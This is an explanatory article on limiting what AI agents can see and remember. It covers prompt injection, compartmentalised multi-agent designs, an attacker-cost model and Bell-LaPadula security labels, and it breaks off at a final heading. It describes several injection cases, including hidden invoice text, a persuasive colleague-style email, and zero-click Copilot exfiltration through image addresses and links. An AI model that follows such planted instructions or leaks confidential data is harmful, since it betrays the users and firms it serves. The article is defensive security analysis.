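# Need-to-know limits on what AI agents can see and remember

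## What does it mean to limit what an AI agent knows?

Need-to-know limits restrict what an AI agent can see and remember while it works for a person or a firm. The term comes from government secrecy, where people with a security clearance may read a file only if their current duties require the information in it. The idea is now also applied to AI systems that read people's mail, search company records and act on what they find. An assistant with access to everything is convenient, but anyone who hijacks it gains access to whatever it can reach. Some people who build and study these systems would show the agent less, while others would let it see nearly everything and police what it does next.

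### Where an agent holds information

A language model takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop until a task is complete. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as more text. The word "agent" long had no settled meaning. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025) recounts gathering 211 definitions on Twitter before he settled on "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same wording. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as a mailbox or a database.

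Information can be stored in four places in such a system. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. They hold general knowledge, such as what an invoice looks like or how notice periods usually work. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory in people and machines, point out that the weights stop changing when training ends, so they hold no information from after that date. The weights don't normally contain a small firm's salaries.

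The context is all the text that the model receives at one step. According to *AgentSys* (2026), a paper on agent security, it contains the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and a running record of the agent's reasoning, actions and results. Each round adds a new turn to the context, so a payslip that the agent opened in round 3 is still there in round 30 unless the designers remove it. Anthropic's guide describes two ways to remove material: clearing old tool results, and compaction, in which the model summarizes a nearly full context and starts a new one from the summary. But these methods exist mainly to save space, and space is no longer very tight. The largest contexts hold millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for several thousand short emails.

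Memory is information that the system stores and can place in the context of a later step or session. It can be as simple as a file of notes that the agent writes and later rereads. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes it as a persistent store that the agent can write to, and stresses that it affects behavior only when a query retrieves stored items into the context, without changing the model's weights. Memory lasts longer than the task that produced it, so the system still holds the information after the reason for having it has ended.

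The last category is information the agent could read but has not. Anthropic describes agents that keep only file paths, saved queries and web links in context, and load the contents when a task requires them. Such an agent may have almost nothing in its context and still be able to load the whole payroll with one tool call. An attacker who can steer that call can get the payroll almost as easily as if the agent had already read it.

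Need-to-know limits apply to an agent's context, its memory and the data its tools can reach. They don't cover the model's weights, because in ordinary products the weights contain nothing about the user and have no files to attach an access list to. That could change if products adopt the technique in *Route to Remember* (2026), which trained a user's memories directly into a model's weights. Private information would then be stored where no permission setting applies. The method did well on recent material, but the model lost facts as they aged and could not detect when a fact had never been stored, so the paper recommends keeping a text store as well.

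### Why text in the context is dangerous

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports an example that the security company Barracuda described as a real case. An ordinary-looking invoice arrives by email with hidden text that instructs the AI summarizing the inbox to add a priority item saying the supplier's payment details have changed. The employee trusts the summary and wires the money to the attacker. The attack works even if the assistant can't make payments, because it only has to read the email and write a summary.

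Programmers have largely stopped similar attacks on other software. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and programmers prevent this by passing the user's entry to the database so that the database never treats it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that this fix isn't available for language models because they have no separate channel for commands. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

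A planted sentence can affect distant parts of an agent's work because of how the models are designed. Most language models are transformers, in which every token in the context can bear on every other; Anthropic's guide notes that n tokens make n² pairs. This lets an agent connect a clause in a contract with a date in a calendar, but it also lets a line in an invoice affect a choice twenty steps later. Users leave many choices open, such as which bill to pay, an example from *ARGUS* (2026), and the agent has to settle them from whatever its context contains. The planted text does not have to look like an order. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an agent mistaking data for a command and data slanting the agent's judgment. A supplier's email that misstates the agreed price would be enough to slant its judgment, and a filter that looks for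 commands would let the email through.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a benchmark of 30 agents and 1,054 test cases in which the attacks succeeded against a GPT-4 agent about one time in four. Newer models resist crude commands better, but attackers have adapted. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email that reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting. Its action items include an assurance that the recipient's "assistant tool" has full authority to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. The email worked half the time in tests against ChatGPT.

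### Need-to-know and least privilege

Two old security rules apply here and are easily confused. Need-to-know lets someone read information only if their current task requires it, in addition to any general clearance they need. Least privilege covers permissions of every kind, and gives a program or person only those that its task requires. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed least privilege among their design principles for secure systems in 1975. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) apply it to agents and add that an extra permission should expire as soon as the action that required it ends.

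In ordinary software, what a program may read and what it may do can stay fairly separate. A backup program reads every file in the firm, but its code has already fixed what it does next. What an AI agent reads goes into its context, which shapes its next action. Permission to read therefore brings in secrets that a later action can carry out again, along with the words of whoever wrote the material. If an agent may read incoming mail, for example, any stranger with the address can put text in front of the model.

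*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published in December 2026, describes three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. None required a click from the victim. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) explains how they worked. The attacker's email sat unopened in the inbox. When the employee next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot pulled the email into its context, followed the hidden instructions and sent confidential data out of the company. Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and the researchers know of no real victims. Copilot's job included reading both the inbox and the confidential data. The attacks worked because both were in the same context and Copilot could send data outside the company.

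David C relays a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have only the privileges that person would be given. An agent would therefore lose its sensitive tools while reading a stranger's email. The rule is appealingly simple, but applied strictly, it would stop an agent from opening a contract to answer the supplier's question about it.

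An agent also needs limits on what it discloses, even when it has a legitimate need to read the information. *GreyZone* (2026), a study of threats to agent applications, describes a collaboration agent that may read private information to help one user but must not disclose it to another.

### An office agent, built two ways

An office agent at a firm of twenty people might be able to read and send mail, read and change the calendar, open the contracts and payroll records, and browse the web.

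The simplest setup is one agent with one context. On Monday morning the office manager asks why a driver's overtime looks wrong, and the agent opens the payroll records. Then she asks whether the cleaning contract renews automatically. The agent opens the contract, finds the cleaning company's last email, checks its website, and adds that the deadline for giving notice falls in the week she is on leave. Broad access is worth having for remarks like that. But the context now holds salaries, a contract, an outsider's email and a web page, and the agent has a tool that sends mail. If the email or the web page contains a hidden instruction to forward the salaries, the agent already has the data and the tool it would need to do so.

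The other version splits the work among several agents, each with its own context and its own permissions.

| Agent | What it can read | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The user's request and the other agents' answers | Start the other agents |
| Mail agent | The mailbox | Send mail |
| Calendar agent | The calendar | Change appointments |
| Contracts agent | The contracts | Answer questions about them |
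| Payroll agent | The payroll records | Answer questions about them |
| Web agent | Public web pages | Open links |

The question about the cleaning contract now starts the contracts, mail and web agents, but not the payroll agent. An instruction hidden in the cleaning company's email reaches an agent that could leak a lot of correspondence but no salaries. The instruction might still reach the coordinator in the mail agent's answer, and if the coordinator can query payroll without restriction, salaries could still leak. The remark about the manager's leave is also less likely to appear, because the calendar agent was not queried.

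Giving sub-agents separate contexts does not by itself limit what they can access. A sub-agent that starts with an empty context but has every tool can soon load payroll records into it. Anthropic recommends sub-agents for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Each can work through tens of thousands of tokens on a narrow task and return a summary of one or two thousand, which keeps the main agent's context uncluttered.

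### Three answers

One approach is to divide access by need. Zhang and colleagues propose a design, AgentSandbox, in which a long-lived agent keeps the user's profile and never deals with the outside world. For each task, the system creates a short-lived agent, and a filter passes it only the data that the task requires. Suppose the user wants a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns a note that authorizes a $500 payment to the attacker. Only the short-lived agent sees the note, and that agent ends with the task, so the instruction cannot affect later work. The system also checks what that agent sends out and what it returns. In the researchers' tests, the design stayed useful while greatly reducing the privacy risk. The main difficulty is deciding what a task needs before anyone has done it, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* adds that isolating contexts, though effective,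 makes it harder for an agent to combine information from different sources.

Another approach keeps the agent's access broad and controls how information leaves. OpenAI reasons that an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that does harm in the wrong circumstances. Since some manipulation will always succeed, the company puts much of its effort into the sinks. Its Safe Url mechanism is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party, and then either show the user what would be sent or block it. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because people will sometimes fool the worker. The main argument for this approach is that the agent keeps its full view of the user's affairs, but data can leave in many ways. The attacks on Copilot got data out through the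 address of an image, through a link in a document that Copilot itself had written, and through code that escaped its network block, and Faisal observes that each new ability had opened another route.

The remaining proposal is to track the data itself. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to everything derived from it, and checks the label before data leaves or an action runs. In the office, a salary would carry a label that admits only the owner and the bookkeeper. A summary that used the salary would inherit the label, and the mail tool would refuse to send that summary to a supplier. Labels can also mark data as untrusted, so that text from a web page could inform an answer but not trigger a payment. The method is much older than language models. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model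 of Secure Information Flow*, from the 1970s. The method is meant to let one agent work with all the data while each piece keeps its own restrictions. However, it is hard to tell which data a model's output is derived from. Any sentence the model writes may depend on any part of its context, so a cautious system has to put every label in the context on all of the output. After a morning's work, the office agent might be unable to send the cleaning company a simple reply.

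## Does dividing access make an agent less worth attacking?

An agent's value as a target is what an attacker can expect to gain by compromising it once. Dividing access lowers that value, because someone who hijacks the payroll agent gets the payroll records but not the mailbox. Whether it also deters attackers depends on how much money and effort an attack takes, how often it works, and how easily an attacker can use one compromised agent to reach another.

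### A model of the attacker's gain

The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. Suppose the office agent's calendar is worth 10 to an attacker, the contracts 20, the mailbox 30 and the payroll records 40. Each attempted attack costs 3 and succeeds with probability 0.05. The expected gain from an attempt is the probability of success times the total value of everything the agent can reach, and the attempt is worthwhile if that gain exceeds 3.

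| Target | Value | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all four stores | 100 | 5 | +2 |
| Payroll agent | 40 | 2 | −1 |
| Mail agent | 30 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Contracts agent | 20 | 1 | −2 |
| Calendar agent | 10 | 0.5 | −2.5 |

Attacking the single agent pays. Attacking any one of the separate agents doesn't, even though each is exactly as easy to fool as the single agent was. With these numbers an agent has to hold more than 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 to be worth an attempt, and the richest of the four holds 40. (Adding the values up is a simplification, since combined data can be worth more than its parts.)

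Some attackers won't make this calculation. A rival government may want the contracts whatever they cost, and a former employee may just want to cause damage. If someone attacks all four agents anyway, the firm's expected loss is 0.5 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 = 5, the same as before the split, but a total loss is much less likely. With one agent, the firm has a 5% chance of losing everything at once. With four, if the attacks succeed or fail independently, it has about a 19% chance of losing something, but no single breach costs more than 40 and the chance of losing all four is about one in 160,000. A firm that could survive the theft of its contracts but not of everything should still split access, even though it can expect four times as many breaches.

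Splitting access removes the incentive to attack only when an attempt costs between 2 and 5. Above 5, even the single agent isn't worth attacking, so the split makes no difference. Below 2, the payroll agent is worth attacking on its own, and below 0.5 all four agents are. A higher success rate can also remove the deterrent. At a cost of 3, the payroll agent becomes worth attacking once more than 7.5% of attempts succeed. The model also assumes that the four break-ins are unrelated. If a single flaw opens all four agents, because they share a model, a coordinating agent or a login system, the expected gain from exploiting it is back to 5.

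### How much an agent can reach

Most agents today resemble the first row of the table. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that by default an agent acts as a single user with full access to all its tools and data. It can call any tool at any time, even after an attacker takes control of it.

OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers, is an extreme example. It runs continuously and takes requests through chat apps and email. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as having lasting access to its owner's credentials, files and outside services. Any add-on inherits all of the agent's privileges when it loads. All outgoing calls use the same credentials, whether the owner's request or a stranger's document prompted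 them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that OpenClaw also typically runs with the same privileges as the logged-in user, and that its main session has no sandbox (a sealed-off area for running risky software) unless the owner sets one up. OpenClaw is therefore worth nearly as much to an attacker as everything its owner can open.

Very little of that access is in use at any time. *TClone* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a desktop computer, compared what an unrestricted machine exposes with what ordinary tasks require. The machine offered more than 400 system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system) and over 100,000 files, but people and agents doing the tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. Business software shows a similar gap. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026)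 covers 2.4 million users with 3.6 billion permissions and finds that people used 4% of their permissions over 90 days. An agent that works through an employee's account also inherits the unused 96%, so a hijacker can tell it to search folders the employee may never have noticed.

Oso has an interest in the finding because it sells access-control software, but the gap is too large for that to account for it. A more serious problem is that both studies count permissions or files without measuring their value. The 4% that an office manager uses probably includes the mailbox and the payroll, which is most of what a thief would want. Removing unused access, if a firm can identify it, should reduce the agent's value to an attacker by much less than 96%.

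Some evidence links broad access to security problems. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026) describes interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Firms that gave AI systems excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many security incidents as firms that didn't. Teleport, which produced the report, sells products in this area. Firms that are careless about permissions are probably careless about other things too, so the figure can't show how many incidents narrower access would have prevented. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) sorts reports of OpenClaw's security problems by type. Failures of access control, such as weak logins and agents acting beyond their permissions, were the largest category, at 35.3% of the weaknesses.

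### How often attacks work

The model's 5% is low for an agent that reads hostile text. Niu and colleagues built a benchmark of 406 attacks and ran it on OpenClaw and two variants, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five language models. For each attack, they set up a fresh copy of the real software, planted fake credentials with unique markers, and sent the agent an ordinary request that would expose it to the attacker's material. A program then checked whether the markers had leaked or the agent had followed the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The attacks' overall success rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 4.6 on NemoClaw to 70% for GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw.

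Those rates apply only once the malicious material is within the agent's reach. A real attacker has to get it there, which may be hard if the agent reads only internal files but takes one email if it reads the inbox. The software versions also date from March 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, at a 20% success rate the threshold in the model drops from 60 to 15, and the payroll, mail and contracts agents become worth attacking. At 70%, the calendar agent does too.

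But the model also understates the benefit of dividing access, because it assumes that every part is equally easy to fool. The mail agent reads text from strangers, while the payroll agent reads figures that the bookkeeper entered. If nothing from outside ever reaches the payroll agent, a hidden instruction can't reach it either. Separating the two therefore makes the payroll records safer, as well as reducing what an attacker gains by fooling one agent. Kim and colleagues tested a design that hands untrusted data to a separate agent with few privileges and checks what comes back before any sensitive action. Successful attacks fell to zero on both of their benchmarks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the share of tasks that the agent completed while resisting attack rose from 28% to 56%, which is a large improvement but still only slightly more than half.

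The effect of dividing access depends on where a firm puts the boundaries. If it splits the payroll records between two agents that both read incoming mail, an attacker who takes over one agent gets only half the records, but each attack is just as likely to succeed. Keeping outside mail away from any agent that handles payroll makes an attack on those records less likely to succeed.

### What an attack costs

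The best recent evidence on the cost of an attack comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in, then told AI models to take administrative control of the network's research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only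 in April.

The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. One set of Windows protections was off because it clashed with the simulation. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most real networks. The models started with a connection to the network, which an outside attacker would first have to obtain.

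AISI had divided Zero Energy itself into three "forests", groups of Windows accounts and machines with separate administration, for corporate work, management and research. The models still got into the research forest, but a mistake in a router's settings helped them by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These runs are therefore a poor guide to how much that boundary would have added to the cost of the attack.

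Breaking into a network is different from hijacking an agent with a planted email, and $168 covers only the use of the AI model, not the attacker's time or the risk of arrest. But if an attack succeeds every time at that price, the threshold is $168, and few firms have a payroll file worth less than that to a thief. Cheaper models are pushing costs down further. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for one long attempt at its simulated networks: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the weights of the last two. The cheaper attempts may well fail more often.

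Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and that cheap, capable open models have helped cut attackers' costs. The agency says none of the weaknesses attackers are exploiting are new.

Prompt injection is probably even cheaper per victim. An attacker has to write and test the hidden text, but can then email it to ten thousand firms for almost nothing. Spread over that many attempts, the 3 in the model becomes negligible, and even the calendar agents are worth attacking. Splitting access is therefore not a reliable way to deter attackers, at least when attacks are this easy to copy, but it still limits what they gain from each success.

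### When one break-in opens everything

Even that limit depends on the compartments failing separately. Suppose some fraction *r* of successful attacks on the payroll agent also open the other three stores. The expected gain from attacking it becomes 0.05 × (40 + 60*r*), which exceeds the cost of 3 once *r* is above one third. For the calendar agent, the expected gain is 0.05 × (10 + 90*r*), which exceeds the cost once *r* is above about 56%. An agent that holds almost nothing worth stealing can then be the best first target if it is left unguarded.

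If all four agents run on the same model, break-ins might spread more easily, because an attacker has to write a text only once and a text that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling the rest. Using models from different companies might help. In one group of 20 tests on NemoClaw, where an add-on came with a malicious script, Niu and colleagues found 8 in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran the script and GPT-5.4 declined, although Opus was much safer overall. Mixing the two would make it harder to compromise every agent, but it would also give an attacker two different sets of weaknesses to try.

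The coordinating agent is another weak point, since it reads what all the others send back. RK (2026), in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*, describes a model that summarizes an untrusted document for a second agent, which has permission to change a live system. Whoever wrote the document can then influence that system without having been granted access. The office coordinator is exposed in the same way. Separate permissions on the mailbox and the payroll records don't prevent this, because every agent stays within its own permissions.

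The parts beneath the agents also matter: the program that runs them, the files they share and the place where they keep their passwords. NemoClaw differs from OpenClaw in running the tools under a separate user account from the main program. Averaged over the five models, this lowered the success rate of attacks by only 1.8 percentage points, probably because it separated two parts of the software but left the agent able to reach everything it had before. SeClaw, which adds many more defenses, brought the average down from 53.5% to 34.9%. Much of the improvement came from removing features, such as add-ons' ability to bring their own code into the main program. Separating contexts also helped somewhat. For attacks in which secrets spill over within a long conversation or between agents that share a workspace, the success rate against SeClaw was 14 points lower than against OpenClaw.

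### Three cases

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak, which they describe in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). An outsider's email could get Copilot to send out confidential data without a click from the victim. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack chained several bypasses, including one that got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. The attack exposed anything in Copilot's context, which could include emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations, according to UNU's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft finished its fix that May, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone had used the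 flaw maliciously.

If compartments had kept the assistant that read outside mail from opening SharePoint or Teams, the EchoLeak attacker could have taken little besides correspondence. That would still be a serious loss, since people email each other contracts and passwords. Keeping strangers' emails apart from all private data would have protected more. In his blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison blames a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text, and a way to send data out. The Copilot attacks that Simonovich published in December 2026, nineteen months after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, relied on the same combination.

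A 2026 flaw in OpenClaw let an attacker steal an authentication token, the digital key that proves to the software who is in charge, after one click by the victim (*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, 2026). With the token, the attacker could take full control of the agent and run any code on the victim's computer. Limiting what the model could see would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need to manipulate the model. Dividing the work among sub-agents in one OpenClaw installation would not have helped either, because the token controlled all of them. Separate installations on separate machines, each with its own token, would have limited the damage to one machine.

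Dividing an agent's access does not make a compartment less worth attacking if it holds the credentials for all the others, because it is then worth as much as all of them together. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) warns that an attacker who gets past the first boundary can collect passwords, private keys and access tokens in bulk, and then pose as the owner on other systems.

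The third case concerns add-ons. Niu and colleagues cite a count of more than 1,184 malicious Skills, packages of instructions and code that extend the agent, on OpenClaw's official marketplace. A Skill can come with a Plugin, which runs as ordinary code inside the agent's main program. In their tests, malicious Plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model the agent used, because the code never passed through the model. They failed every time on SeClaw, which does not load them. Limiting the model's context would not protect against such code, but limiting which credentials are stored on the machine would, because the Plugin can steal only what it finds there.

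### Hijacked agents and human insiders

Comparing a hijacked agent to a disloyal employee, as people often do, is misleading. An employee who sells the payroll file chooses to do it, usually because of something like debts or a grudge. An employer can look for such motives when hiring and watch for them later, and the prospect of prison deters many people. An agent may work perfectly until it opens a malicious email and then leak the same file a minute later, with no motive that anyone could have discovered. Testing can show how often known attacks succeed against a model, but it can't guarantee that the model will resist new ones, and the threat of punishment does not deter the agent.

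A tricked agent is more like an honest employee who believes a convincing phone call. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong person. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) applies the term to agents that work through their user's account, and adds that logs don't reliably show whether the agent or the user took an action. After a leak, an investigator may be unable to say which of them leaked the data. This also weakens the controls on human insiders, since a dishonest employee can blame the agent.

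People also tend to betray their employers one at a time. A firm that requires two employees to approve each large payment is safer because a thief has to corrupt both, and either might report the attempt. Two copies of the same model offer much less protection because the same forged invoice could fool both, or even twenty copies at once.

Some of the differences favor the agent. A firm can't make an employee forget the payroll, but it can wipe an agent's context and start again. This works only if the attack hasn't reached anything the agent will reload. Niu and colleagues tested attacks meant to survive a restart by planting instructions in the agent's memory or settings, and these worked between 10% and 80% of the time, depending on the model and the software.

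Permissions are also easier to change for software than for staff. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that firms settled for granting access by job role because nobody could reset a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can work out the permissions each time it assigns a task. If the agent doesn't have the payroll password while it answers an email from the cleaning company, nothing in that email can make it use the password.

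## How do compartments for classified information work?

Governments granted access to secrets task by task long before computers could automate the job. The American system is a useful example because its main rules are public and researchers in the 1970s expressed them in a mathematical form that a computer can enforce.

Presidents set most classification policy by executive order, though Congress has legislated on parts of the system, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. The governing order is *Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama signed in 2009 and which appears to still be in force in December 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises how agencies apply it. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026)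 reports that the Defense Department introduced a system in November 2026 to help manage its growing volume of classified material.

### Levels, clearances and compartments

Officials classify information at one of three levels, depending on how much harm they could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause. Confidential is for information whose disclosure would damage national security, Secret is for "serious damage", and Top Secret is for "exceptionally grave damage". Officials have to be able to describe the damage, and the information has to fall under one of eight headings, such as military plans or intelligence sources. If they have significant doubts about whether to classify the information, they should leave it unclassified. If they doubt only which level to use, they should pick the lower one.

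A clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see information up to a given level, but it doesn't entitle them to read any particular file. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, which the order defines as requiring specific information to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized government function. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies Russian submarines therefore has no right to a Secret file on Iranian missiles. Whoever holds the file usually decides whether the analyst needs it.

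For some material, agencies don't want to rely on that person's judgment alone, so they also keep a list of the people allowed access. Sensitive compartmented information covers intelligence sources and methods, such as intercepted communications and satellite images. Special access programs protect other secrets too, including weapons under development. Normally only six senior officials, including the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, or their principal deputies, may create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough. They must also review each program every year. For extraordinarily sensitive programs, an agency head can limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director.

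Joining a compartment takes a formal process that ordinary need-to-know doesn't. A manager nominates an analyst who needs access for a particular job, and the officials in charge of the compartment approve the request. The analyst then attends a briefing on what the compartment protects, signs another agreement and goes on the access list. When the job ends, a security officer debriefs the analyst and removes them from the list. Each compartment has a code word or abbreviation that appears on its documents. For instance, the marking TOP SECRET//SI/TK means that a document draws on both communications intercepts and satellite collection, and a reader needs approval for both.

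Compartments restrict access separately from classification levels, so a general with a Top Secret clearance can be barred from a program whose files are only Secret. The small firm's payroll would make a natural compartment, open only to the owner and the bookkeeper, even if the contracts were equally sensitive.

### How markings pass from one document to the next

Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials authorized in writing may decide that a new piece of information is classified, a decision called original classification. They must also set a date or event for its declassification. The default is ten years if they can't name an earlier date or event, and they can extend it to as many as 25 years for more sensitive material. These time limits don't apply to information that would reveal human intelligence sources or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

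Far more often, people practice derivative classification, which means reusing information that is already classified. Anyone who summarizes or paraphrases a Secret report must carry its markings into the new document, and needs no special authority to do so. If there are several sources, the writer lists them and applies the longest classification period among them. For facts that don't come from a marked document, the writer can use a classification guide, which lists what people must protect about a subject, at what level and for how long. A guide to a new aircraft might leave its existence unclassified but make its top speed Secret.

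Writers also mark each portion of a document separately. Suppose an analyst writes one paragraph from a Secret source due for declassification in 2032 and another from a Top Secret source due in 2045. She marks the paragraphs (S) and (TS), marks the whole report Top Secret, and gives it the 2045 date. A colleague with a Secret clearance can't have the report, but she can send him a copy of the first paragraph. When only a small part of a document is classified, under the order, writers should move that part to an addendum if they can, so the rest can circulate.

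Portion marking works as long as the analyst knows where each paragraph came from. If she blends the two sources into one argument, she has to mark all of it Top Secret or work out which sentences don't draw on the second source. A language model's summaries raise the same problem.

### The mathematics of Bell and LaPadula

Early shared computers made these rules hard to enforce, because people with different clearances wanted to use the same machine at once. In a report for the US Air Force, Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a model of what it would mean for such a machine to be secure. Every program and every file gets a label, which consists of a level and a set of categories. The categories stand for projects or compartments. One label *dominates* another if its level is at least as high and its set includes all of the other's categories:

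(level₁, categories₁) dominates (level₂, categories₂) if level₁ ≥ level₂ and categories₁ ⊇ categories₂.

A program may read a file only if the program's label dominates the file's. Neither of the labels (Top Secret, {satellites}) and (Secret, {satellites, intercepts}) dominates the other. A program with the first label can't read a file with the second because the program lacks the intercepts category, and a program with the second label can't read a file with the first because the program's level is too low.

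A report that combines the two files needs the higher of the two levels and all the categories from both, which gives (Top Secret, {satellites, intercepts}). This is the least restrictive label that dominates both files' labels. A set of labels forms a lattice if every pair has such a label and also a most restrictive label that both dominate. Four levels (counting Unclassified) and eight categories allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, but *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) describes a lattice based on common military practice that used only 21 of them.

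Bell and LaPadula proved that a computer which starts in a secure state stays secure if its labels never change and it grants only new access that satisfies the rule. The proof is a short induction showing that because each step preserves security, any number of steps does. A secure computer may still be useless, since, as Bell and LaPadula acknowledge, one could choose rules under which nobody ever gets access to anything. They also extended the theorem to let programs' clearances rise and files' classifications fall. Under that version, a computer that declassified every file overnight would still count as secure, so the protection depends on sound decisions about the labels.

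A category is also cruder than need-to-know, because it records which projects someone works on but not whether their current task requires a particular file. An agent with a payroll category could read every salary in the firm even if it had only been asked about one driver's overtime.

### No read up, no write down

The reading rule, nicknamed "no read up", leaves a gap by itself, which Bell and LaPadula noticed at the end of their 1973 report. A program that can add text to a low-level file might add Secret information, which a program without Secret clearance could then read. A second rule, "no write down", closes this gap by letting a program write to a file only if the file's label dominates the program's.

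The need for this rule is clearest with a Trojan horse, a useful program that secretly works against its user. In an example from Sandhu, Tom lets Dick read a private file but keeps it from Harry. Dick edits the file with a text editor that Harry gave him. The editor works well, but Harry has also written it to copy the file secretly and give him permission to read the copy. Harry gets the contents even though Dick is loyal and Tom set the permissions correctly.

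Now suppose that Tom and Dick have Secret clearances, Tom's file is Secret, and Harry has no clearance. If the editor runs at the Secret level, it can read the file, but any copy it makes will be Secret or higher, and Harry can't open it. If it runs at the Unclassified level, it can't read the file. The rules don't help if Harry has a Secret clearance too, unless Tom's file also carries a category Harry lacks.

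A hijacked agent is like Dick's editor, and "no write down" is attractive because it works even if nobody notices the hijacking. An agent that has read the payroll can't write to any place without a payroll label, whether or not an attacker has fooled it. The rule assumes that anything a program has read could end up in anything it writes.

People get more latitude. A user with Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because she is trusted to leave the secrets out, but she has to log in at the Unclassified level to do it. *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell, 1974) also allows exemptions for trusted programs if someone first shows that they won't leak information in the way the rule is meant to prevent. It is hard to see how a language model could meet that condition while attackers can still redirect it with an email.

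But the two rules don't prevent the hijacking itself. They always permit reading down, so a Top Secret program may read a stranger's message and any instructions in it. A related model by Kenneth Biba, which Sandhu describes, addresses this problem. Its labels record how trustworthy information is, and a program may not read anything less trustworthy than itself. An agent with permission to pay invoices then couldn't read incoming mail, which is safe but inconvenient because invoices come by mail. Several products for the military combined the two models, with separate labels for secrecy and trustworthiness.

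Information can also leak without a file transfer. A Secret program could take up much of the computer's memory, then release it, and an unclassified program could read the changes as a code. Sandhu reports that such covert channels can carry several million bits per second if nobody has tried to limit them, and that closing them tends to slow the machine down. An AI agent might leak information in a similar way by choosing which of two harmless web pages to open, if an attacker can see the visits.

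### Four ways to run a classified computer

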